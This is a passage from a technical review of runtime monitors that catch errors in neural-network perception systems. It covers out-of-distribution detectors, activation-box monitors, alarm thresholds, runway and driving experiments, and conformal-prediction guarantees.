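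The proposed explanation is that a signal's frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier is about to make a mistake. This effect is real but tiny. The average change was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the change alone would rank an error above a correct answer only about 54 per cent of the time. Removing the frequency features raised the best-documented run's score from 90.9 to 95.8 per cent, although the two versions were trained for different lengths of time.

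The headline comparison is also open to doubt. The detector's training and test errors both came from the validation set, so the scores may partly reflect memorised images. The softmax score reached only 50.5 per cent, although it normally does much better than chance at finding CIFAR-10 errors. The detector is small and fast enough to try. It has 1.3 million parameters, 5 per cent as many as the classifier, uses 5.2 megabytes of memory and takes 15 milliseconds per image. But a team would have to train several detectors and test each one on errors not used in its training.

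### What each monitor needs

The choice often depends on what the developers have access to. A company that buys a perception system from a supplier may see only its outputs, which rules out boxes and activation patterns. The memory figures below assume a layer of 512 neurons, ten classes with three boxes each, 50,000 training images and four bytes per number:

| Monitor | Access to the network | Needed to build it | Memory and delay in use |
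|---|---|---|---|
| ODD rules | None | Ranges set by engineers, and suitable sensors | A few comparisons |
| Image properties | None | Training images without labels | Two limits per property; one pass over the pixels |
| On/off patterns | One ReLU layer | Labelled training data | Up to 3 MB as a plain array; a decision diagram can be far larger |
| Boxes | One or more layers | Labelled training data | 0.1 MB; under a millisecond in Henzinger and colleagues' tests |
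| Mahalanobis distance | One layer | Training data, with labels for class averages | 1 MB; one matrix calculation |
| Nearest neighbour | One layer | Training data, with labels to leave out errors | 100 MB; a search through the stored images |
| Softmax and entropy | Output scores | A threshold | Almost none |
| Energy score | Logits | A threshold | Almost none |
| Ensemble | Outputs of every network | Training of the extra networks | Computing multiplied by the number of networks |
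| Monte Carlo dropout | Control over individual neurons | Usually a network trained with dropout | 10 to 50 runs per image |
| Consistency over time | Outputs | Rules, or training labels | A delay of one or more images |
| Spectral detector | Five layers | Labelled failures | 5 MB; 15 milliseconds |

Most of these monitors also need labelled data for setting the threshold, even if they need none to calculate the score.

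### Connecting the monitors

Dario and colleagues arrange their monitors in series. They put the ODD rules first because they treat in-distribution inputs as a subset of the inputs inside the ODD. The limits on image properties come next, and only images that pass both checks reach the network. A box monitor then examines the activations behind each detection. An alarm at any stage rejects the image.

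Torens and colleagues instead ran two monitors alongside the network and sent all the results to a software switch, which marked the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor raised an alarm. In their flight tests, the network and both monitors shared one computer. They acknowledge that certification may require separate hardware. On a shared computer, a single crash could disable the network and both monitors.

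The system also needs a fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. An air taxi can abort its landing and fly to another site. The taxiing aircraft in He and Schumann's work can change to a different network or a conventional controller. Developers have to compare the monitor's delay with the time the fallback needs, because a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to work.

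*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) sets out a development process that begins with the system's requirements. Engineers identify the inputs, outputs and intermediate results where a failure could violate a requirement, build a monitor for each, test the monitors, and keep logs in operation to find the failures they missed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that monitors are easier to test than the network because a monitor outputs only yes or no and engineers can generate test cases for it. To test a monitor that is meant to catch wrong outputs, they suggest artificially altering some images and checking that the monitor flags them as out-of-distribution (OOD).

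That check is useful for confirming that the software works, but it doesn't measure whether the monitor catches the network's errors, which is what matters for safety. A monitor could pass by rejecting every brightened cat, including those the network recognises, and still accept the frog that the network classifies as a ship. A better test uses labelled images, both ordinary and altered, and counts how many of the network's errors and how many of its correct answers the monitor rejects.

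## Setting the alarm threshold and judging the monitor

Running a monitor on labelled images sorts them into four groups: errors it rejects, errors it accepts, correct outputs it rejects and correct outputs it accepts. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that summarise these groups. In the simple form that Dario and colleagues use, each measure is a share of all images:

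safety gain = errors rejected / all images

residual hazard = errors accepted / all images

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / all images

True alarms increase the safety gain, and false alarms increase the availability cost. The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the monitor's recall, the share of errors it catches. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the monitor's false-alarm rate.

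Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and its monitor rejects 60 of those errors and 90 correct outputs. As shares of all 1,000 images, the safety gain is 6 per cent, the residual hazard 4 per cent and the availability cost 9 per cent. The recall is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent. The monitor accepts 850 outputs, of which 40, or 4.7 per cent, are wrong. Rejecting 150 outputs at random would catch about 15 errors and leave about 10 per cent of the accepted outputs wrong, so this monitor is much better than chance.

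### When errors are rare

A monitor that catches 95 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of correct outputs would be excellent by the standards of current research. How useful its alarms are depends on how often the network is wrong:

| Per million images | Network wrong on 20 per cent | Network wrong on 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 190,000 | 950 |
| False alarms | 40,000 | 49,950 |
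| Share of alarms that are genuine | 83 per cent | 1.9 per cent |

With the better network and a camera that takes ten images a second, the monitor would raise an alarm about every two seconds, and 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alarms to be genuine. Improving a network therefore makes the same monitor's alarms less likely to be genuine, because more of the outputs it checks are correct.

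### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks errors above correct outputs. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it would be the same for both networks in the table. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

Two monitors can have the same AUROC but rank outputs differently. Monitor A scores half of the errors above every correct output, but its scores do not separate the other errors from correct outputs. Monitor B scores half of the correct outputs below every error, but its scores do not separate the other correct outputs from errors.

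| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Errors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent | 50.5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| False-alarm rate when catching 95 per cent of errors | 90 per cent | 47.5 per cent |

Monitor A is far better if false alarms are expensive, and monitor B is better if the system must catch nearly every error.

Real monitors also raise many false alarms at high recall. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for a network that detects objects in three dimensions. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24 per cent when it caught half of the failures, 64 per cent when it caught 90 per cent, and 76 per cent when it caught 95 per cent. At 99 per cent recall, every version had a false-alarm rate above 90 per cent.

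AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores are. If every error scores 0.501 and every correct output 0.500, AUROC is 100 per cent, but a threshold that is off by a thousandth can make the monitor useless. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups. Developers picking a threshold still need to know its recall and false-alarm rate.

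### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The images are synthetic and come from Google Earth Studio. They split the 7,868 training images inside the operational design domain (ODD) by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. A random split would have leaked training data into the validation set because images of the same runway are so similar.

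The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network designed for speed, trained for a further 20 epochs. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70 per cent of the area the two boxes covered together. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. The overlap requirement is strict, so some of the errors may be boxes that were only slightly misplaced.

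The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways. Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of them. (Its reported recall of 78.1 per cent implies at least 21.9 per cent, since each image contains exactly one runway, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.)

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked four image properties, and the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checked the detector's activations against boxes. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the paper and the other three follow from them. All are percentages, and all but the last are shares of the 2,212 images:

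| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught by rejecting as many at random | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 18.1 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
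| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 8.2 | 17.7 |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31.1 per cent of all images. They accepted 59.2 per cent of the images, and the output was wrong for 17.7 per cent of those, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2 per cent of all images, compared with 9.7 per cent for the monitors.

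The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors, while random rejection would have caught about 92, give or take 8, so the difference could easily be luck. The detector was wrong almost as often on images inside the approach cone (20 per cent) as on those outside it (22 per cent). The OOD monitor's result was even closer to that of random rejection. Only the OMS monitor clearly did better, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection. Adding the other two monitors to it nearly quadrupled the number of rejected images and lowered the error rate of the accepted ones by less than half a percentage point.

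Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because they caught largely different errors. But monitors that reject images at random also catch different errors, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Three independent monitors with the same individual safety gains would together catch 10.2 points of errors, slightly more than the 9.7 these monitors caught.

The availability cost is slightly too high for the ODD monitor because it counts a correct output outside the ODD as a false alarm, although the system isn't supposed to operate there. But the result is similar for images inside the approach cone, where the other two monitors caught 33 per cent of the errors and rejected 24 per cent of the correct outputs.

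### Corrupted runway images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions to the test images at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor played no part because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | Caught by OOD monitor | Correct outputs rejected by OOD monitor | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct outputs rejected by OMS monitor |
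|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Mild fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Severe fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under mild noise, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. Rejecting everything is sensible under severe noise, when four outputs in five are wrong. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images and caught fewer errors than random rejection would have.

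The OMS monitor missed most errors under every corruption. Under severe noise, it caught only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error, probably because the noise disturbed the activations the monitor relied on.

Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for images from a faulty camera. A high rejection rate is also acceptable for foggy images, but because fog is outside the ODD, not because it is rare. The OOD monitor was rejecting images that the ODD monitor could not identify without weather data. Dario and colleagues still conclude that availability is too low for any of these monitors to be used in a safety-critical system.

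### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough

Many published tests give a monitor credit for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, even those the network gets right. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains that AUROC has the same formula for detecting outliers and for detecting errors, and only the labels differ.

Guérin and colleagues, who introduced the idea of model scope, tested how well OOD detection works as a substitute for detecting a network's errors. They paired each of three image datasets with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and used two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar data were new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even for new classes, where the network is always wrong, this detector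 missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. For altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

An OOD detector can score well mostly because the test contains a large share of new images. Suppose a classifier is right on 93 per cent of familiar images, and half of the test images are new, meaning they belong to classes it does not know. For every 100 images of each kind, it gets 7 familiar and all 100 new ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags only the new images, so it catches 100 of the 107 errors, or 93 per cent. In use, perhaps only one image in 100 is new. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier then gets all 100 new images and 693 familiar ones wrong, and the same detector catches 13 per cent of the errors.

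The choice of task can also change which monitor performs best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. The box monitor from *Outside the Box* had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar inputs. Building the boxes without misclassified training images raised its average recall of errors from 75 to 77 per cent, while its average precision, the share of alarms that were genuine, stayed at 68 per cent.

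These detectors may not even be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that some methods measure uncertainty and others measure distance between features, neither of which is the same as unfamiliarity. A familiar but ambiguous image can make a network uncertain, and an image of a new class can produce features close to those of a known class. They found that larger models and more data do not solve this.

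### Current benchmarks

The most direct recent test of error detection is by Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They compared 19 existing methods and their own, CANARY, on classifiers of ImageNet photographs. For each classifier they used 77 shifted test sets, of which 75 were synthetic corruptions and the other two contained naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the classifiers, in per cent:

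| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| Softmax score | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Energy score | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.4 | 52.5 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 |

The softmax score is the simplest method, but only one of the 18 other existing methods had a higher AUROC on any of these three classifiers, and only by 0.02 points. On CIFAR-100, however, a method called fDBD beat the softmax score by about one point. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing on one of the three classifiers and fairly good on another, so a developer can't rely on results from a different network.

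Shin and Kim's explanation is that most distance measures capture how well an image fits one class and not the others, which the softmax score already reflects. CANARY therefore removes the directions in which activations vary most across the training images. It measures how far what remains of an image's activations is from the training examples of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the softmax score. Across five classifiers, CANARY did at least as well as the softmax score on 382 of 385 test sets by the paper's main measure, and was only slightly worse on the other three. It can't catch an error if the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

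An AUROC of 85.5 per cent is still far below what a safety engineer needs. If the scores of errors and correct outputs followed two bell curves of equal width, catching 95 per cent of the errors would mean rejecting about 56 per cent of the correct outputs.

Combining an error detector with an OOD detector helps only a little. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, required each image to pass two thresholds, one for each detector. They measured F1, which here combines the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. On ImageNet, with unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, the softmax score alone reached 70.6 per cent and the best combination reached 70.7. With very different images, the figures were 79.1 and 79.6 per cent. These gains are optimistic because the researchers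 chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data.

Results also vary with the kind of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine types of anomaly, and no detector was best for all of them. The detector best at detecting changed dynamics had a trade-off between accuracy and delay. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, reports that measured performance depends heavily on the out-of-distribution samples chosen for the test, and that fields other than image analysis lack standard datasets for comparison.

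Methods that predict a network's accuracy on a whole dataset, rather than its errors on single images, have similar limits. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Some worked on synthetic corruptions, but none worked on every kind of real-world shift.

### Choosing a threshold

Developers need three separate sets of data, one to build the monitor, one to set its threshold and one to judge the result. To set the threshold, they calculate the monitor's score for each labelled image in the second set, try every possible cut-off and keep the one that works best. If the images come from drives or runways, no drive or runway should appear in more than one set.

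"Best" should reflect the consequences of each mistake. If a missed error is r times as bad as a false alarm, the developers should minimise

r × residual hazard + availability cost

The next table applies this formula to the runway experiment, with both measures in per cent. Lower is better:

| Policy | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 61 | 101 |
| OMS monitor | 23 | 55 | 88 |
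| All three monitors | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| Reject every image | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At r = 5, the best policy is to stop using the network. For an aircraft, acting on a wrong runway position is surely more than five times as bad as discarding a usable image. The calculation shows how little these monitors add when errors are serious, although it treats each image separately, and a system that combines many images could do better.

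The data for setting the threshold should ideally include the threats the system will meet, but developers do not know all of them. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this matters. They applied four monitoring methods to six networks and tested each of the 24 monitors against nine threats, covering new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. They set each threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone or adding the threat under test, the eight other threats, or all nine.

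Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat under test and no others. Many researchers in effect create this condition when they split one set of anomalies between tuning and testing. Their results show how well a monitor handles a threat its developers knew about in advance, although monitors are mainly meant to protect against unknown threats.

Adding the eight other threats did not make up for not knowing the right one. For an unknown threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using only familiar images and choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean:

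g-mean = √(recall × share of correct outputs accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 but accepts no correct outputs, so its g-mean is zero. F1, a more common measure, can be highest for a monitor that rejects everything when most outputs in the tuning data are wrong. In 116 of 864 early experiments, the threshold with the best F1 on the tuning data rejected every test image. Setting the threshold to accept 95 per cent of correct outputs, a common convention, also gave a worse balance than choosing it by g-mean. But the g-mean gives recall and availability equal weight, so it can't replace deciding how bad each kind of mistake is.

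Thresholds set on one kind of anomaly can perform worse on another. In one example from their benchmark, Li and colleagues set both thresholds on CIFAR-100 photographs mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, and F1 was 33.2 per cent. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, F1 fell to 26.0 per cent with the same thresholds, while the best thresholds for the new mixture would have given 31.9 per cent. The best cut-off for the softmax score had moved from 0.93 to 0.37.

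It is also hard to test the monitor of a good network, because the network makes few errors. If it is wrong on one image in 1,000, then 10,000 labelled images contain about ten errors. Even if the monitor catches all ten, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its recall is at least 74 per cent. To show a recall of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, the monitor must catch 59 errors without a miss, which requires about 59,000 labelled images. Some methods set thresholds with a statistical guarantee, but they too need representative data.

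### From images to accidents

Counting errors image by image can still give the wrong impression of a monitor's effect on safety. Guerin and colleagues define their measures more generally, by comparing what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. They tried both approaches on a simulated car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if an object appeared implausibly suddenly. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare:

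| Measure | Counting detection errors | Counting accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 18.7 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Residual hazard | 6.0 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Availability cost | 6.5 per cent | 80 per cent |

On single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with a modest number of false alarms. In the full simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 points, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 time steps, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would stop the car needlessly in 89 per cent of runs if false alarms were independent.

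A false alarm can also be dangerous. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a network looked for a safe place for a drone to make an emergency landing, and a monitor checked each candidate. When they evaluated the candidates individually, the safety gain was 80.5 per cent and the residual hazard 19.5 per cent. When they compared the places where the drone would actually land, the safety gain was only 10.8 per cent and the residual hazard 21.2 per cent. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, so rejecting a good landing place could be more dangerous than having no monitor.

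The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes running the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor to count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. This also tests the fallback, but the results apply only to the simulated scenarios and depend on how realistic they are.

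## Guarantees a monitor can carry

A monitor's measured recall and false-alarm rate describe the images it was tested on. Some monitors also have a mathematical guarantee that extends to untested inputs if certain assumptions hold. Conformal prediction limits how often a monitor's bounds are wrong. Another method proves that small changes to the training images cannot cause false alarms. A verified backup controller can keep a machine safe whatever the network does, but it needs information that perception systems often cannot supply.

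### Conformal prediction

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Overestimates are dangerous, so engineers want to subtract a margin that makes the result safe at least 95 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method introduced by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, finds the margin as follows:

1. Fix the network and collect 999 new images for which the true distance is available. These form the calibration set.
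2. Give each image a score, here the estimated distance minus the true distance.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
4. In operation, subtract the threshold from every estimate.

If the threshold is 3 metres and the network estimates 50 metres, the monitor reports a distance of at least 47 metres.

The guarantee depends on how a new image's score ranks among the calibration scores. Nobody can calculate the new score during operation, but if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being in one of the lowest 950 places, where it is no larger than the threshold.

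With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, conformal prediction sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that position is greater than n, no finite threshold guarantees the error rate. An error rate of 5 per cent therefore needs at least 19 examples, and one in a million needs at least 999,999. Like testing, conformal prediction needs a very large number of examples to support very low failure rates.

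The argument requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines as the property that reordering the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a thousand consecutive images from one drive followed by an image from another drive are not.

The network does not have to be accurate because, once it is fixed, the guarantee depends on the scores being exchangeable (*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, 2026). A poor network gets a large threshold. If it often overestimates by 40 metres, the monitor subtracts about 40 metres from every estimate, and the resulting bound is valid but useless. The calibration images must be separate from the training images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives independence between the two sets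 as the most straightforward justification. A network usually does better on images it was trained on, so reusing them would make the threshold too small.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 95 per cent is an average over new inputs and over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A particular set of 999 examples may give a threshold slightly too low or too high, and the true success rate with that threshold usually falls between about 93.6 and 96.3 per cent.

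Differences between groups of inputs can be much larger. Suppose 90 per cent of driving is by day and the bound is correct for 99 per cent of daytime images but only 59 per cent of night-time ones. The average is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 59 = 95 per cent, so the guarantee holds even though the monitor is unreliable at night. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately on night-time images, provided they know that night matters and have enough examples.

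They cannot do the same for every individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage at each input only by giving intervals of infinite average length. A calibration set will almost never contain the exact image the camera has just taken, and the other images provide no information about the error on that image unless we assume that similar images have similar errors. Engineers can still measure how far a method falls short of 95 per cent coverage at each input, which is the subject of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

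Averages are especially misleading when failures are rare. If a network is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time. It misses every error yet still meets a guarantee that 95 per cent of its verdicts are correct.

Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on errors alone. They collect 999 of the network's errors, calculate the monitor's alarm score for each, and set the threshold at the 50th lowest score. By the same argument about ranks, the monitor will catch at least 95 per cent of future errors on average. With only 19 errors, they would set the threshold at the lowest score, which still satisfies the guarantee on average but leaves a 38 per cent chance that the monitor's true recall is below 95 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 59 errors, the same number that a direct test of the monitor needs.

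The guarantee also requires future errors to be exchangeable with the collected ones, so it does not cover new kinds of error. Like ordinary threshold tuning, it protects best against threats the developers already know about.

### Requirements that extend over time

Many safety requirements concern a period of time, for example that the gap to the car ahead has stayed above a minimum for the last half-second. Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which measures how well the system meets each one. This measure, called robustness, is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it doesn't.

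Suppose the gap exceeded the minimum by 4, 3 and 5 metres at three successive moments. The robustness of "always above the minimum" is 3, the smallest margin, and that of "above the minimum at least once" is 5, the largest. When two requirements are joined with "and", the robustness of the result is the smaller of their values; with "or", it is the larger.

A conformal monitor predicts the robustness from images, subtracts a calibrated threshold, and certifies the moment as safe if the result is above zero. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) tests such monitors on traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent. It calibrates them on 1,066 scenarios of 8.8 seconds each and tests them on 567 others. The monitors receive small bird's-eye pictures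 generated from the recordings, which are probably easier to work from than images from a car's own camera.

The researchers calibrated for two guarantees. The weaker one covers a single random moment in a new scenario, so each calibration score is the error at one random moment. The stronger one covers every moment in the scenario at once, so each score is the largest error in a whole scenario. The table shows results for one monitor, with every requirement covering five consecutive time steps. The letters are the paper's labels for three safety-critical conditions, and the figures are percentages of all moments:

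| Requirement | Actually held | Certified under the random-moment guarantee | Certified under the whole-scenario guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front clearance | 100 | 96.9 | 64.1 |
| Condition s | 96 | 85.0 | 52.0 |
| Condition τ | 62 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| Condition h | 40 | 21.2 | 3.6 |
| s, τ and h together | 34 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

A safety argument needs the stronger guarantee, because a car can crash at any moment of a drive. But under that guarantee, the monitor never certified that all three conditions held at once, although they did a third of the time, so a car that braked whenever it lacked a certificate would never move.

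The weaker guarantee held in the tests, but it can hold even when the monitor misses many failures. Condition s failed at about 4 per cent of moments, and the monitor certified 32 per cent of those as safe. These false certificates made up only about 1.3 per cent of all moments, well within the permitted 10 per cent.

A monitor can predict the smallest margin over a period directly, or it can predict the margin at each moment and then take the smallest. Moment-by-moment prediction is easier to learn, but the threshold has to cover the worst of several errors. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, with a requirement covering 17 time steps, the threshold was 2.25 for moment-by-moment prediction and 0.56 for direct prediction.

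### When conditions change

Images of a snowy road are not exchangeable with calibration images collected in summer. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) writes that the guarantees of plans based on conformal prediction "collapse" after such a change.

A robust version keeps the guarantee if engineers can bound how much conditions change. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the change by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in operation. If ε is 2 percentage points, the success rate can fall by at most 2 points, so engineers who want 95 per cent calibrate for 97. With 999 examples, they use the 970th smallest score instead of the 950th.

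If ε is 5 points or more, no finite threshold can guarantee 95 per cent. A calibration set without snow cannot give this guarantee for driving in which one image in ten shows snow, because the difference in how often snow appears already makes ε at least 10 points.

Even small changes can use up most of the allowance. Zhao and colleagues simulated a swarm of drones, calibrating with a reference speed of 6 and testing with 5.9. They estimated an ε of 17 points for one requirement, so the robust method had to calibrate for about 97 per cent to guarantee 80 per cent. Over 50 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction tended to fall short of 80 per cent, while the robust version's results were centred above it. But they estimated ε from flights under the new conditions, and engineers usually lack such data before deployment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often unknown in practice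 and suggest treating it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious.

Other methods use data from the new conditions more directly. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more common each kind of trajectory is in deployment than in training, and weights the calibration scores accordingly. If night drives are three times as common in use as in the calibration set, each night-time score gets three times the weight. Weighting cannot help with conditions that the calibration set lacks. Rahaman's approach uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to account for changed environments, and robust conformal prediction to allow for that model's errors. The supporting experiments used a simulator.

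Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold during operation, making the prediction more cautious after each miss and slightly less cautious after each success. For a target error rate of 5 per cent, the adjustment after a miss is 19 times as large as after a success, so the two balance when one prediction in 20 misses. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also weights misses by their cost, so the system responds more strongly to dangerous ones. In its experiments, this led to substantially fewer violations and lower average costs in the long run than the standard method.

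These methods control a long-run average and react only after a miss. They also require feedback on whether each prediction was right. A monitor that forecasts a car's position can check the forecast a second later, but a monitor that looks for undetected pedestrians may never get data showing that it missed one.

### Monitors that tolerate small changes

Activation monitors often raise false alarms because a slight change in lighting moves a neuron's activation just outside its recorded range. Chih-Hong Cheng ran into this problem with a monitor on a laboratory race track, and *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* describes a way to prevent it.

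For each training image, Cheng uses bound propagation, a technique verifiers also use, to calculate the lowest and highest value each monitored neuron can take if every pixel changes by at most Δ. The monitor's box must contain all these ranges, not just the activations from the training images.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and the training inputs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.7) give activations of 0.8 and 0.5. An ordinary box covers values from 0.5 to 0.8. If x₁ and x₂ can each change by up to 0.05, the activation can change by up to 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the robust box covers 0.35 to 0.95. A new input of (0.53, 0.17) is almost the same as the first training input but gives an activation of 0.89. The ordinary monitor raises an alarm, and the robust monitor accepts the input.

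The method also works for on/off patterns. If a neuron's range includes the cut-off, the monitor accepts both 0 and 1 for that neuron. A pattern of four neurons with two undecided stands for four patterns, but the decision diagram that stores them skips the undecided neurons instead of listing every combination.

An alarm from the monitor guarantees that no training image lies within Δ of the current one. If one did, the ranges calculated for it would contain the current activations, so the monitor would have accepted them. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of inputs. Engineers can apply the limit Δ to the outputs of an intermediate layer instead of the pixels.

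On the race track, the robust version reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. For a camera taking ten images a second, that would mean one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected departures from the operational design domain (ODD), such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, at roughly the same rate, but gives no figure.

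The proof does not cover missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms gave few warnings at all. The robust box always contains the ordinary one, so for the same layer it misses at least as many errors.

The robust monitor is certain to miss any adversarial example made by changing a training image by less than Δ per pixel. The guarantee that prevents false alarms near the training images also makes the monitor accept these examples, whatever the network's answer.

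Activation boxes can also help prove that the network's output is safe. In a method that Cheng and colleagues describe in their tutorial, a verifier takes the box at some layer as its input set and tries to prove that no activations inside it can lead to an unsafe output. This is much easier than verifying the whole network, because the proof skips the image and all the earlier layers. During operation, the monitor checks that the activations are in the box. If the proof succeeded, the output is certain to be safe as long as the monitor raises no alarm.

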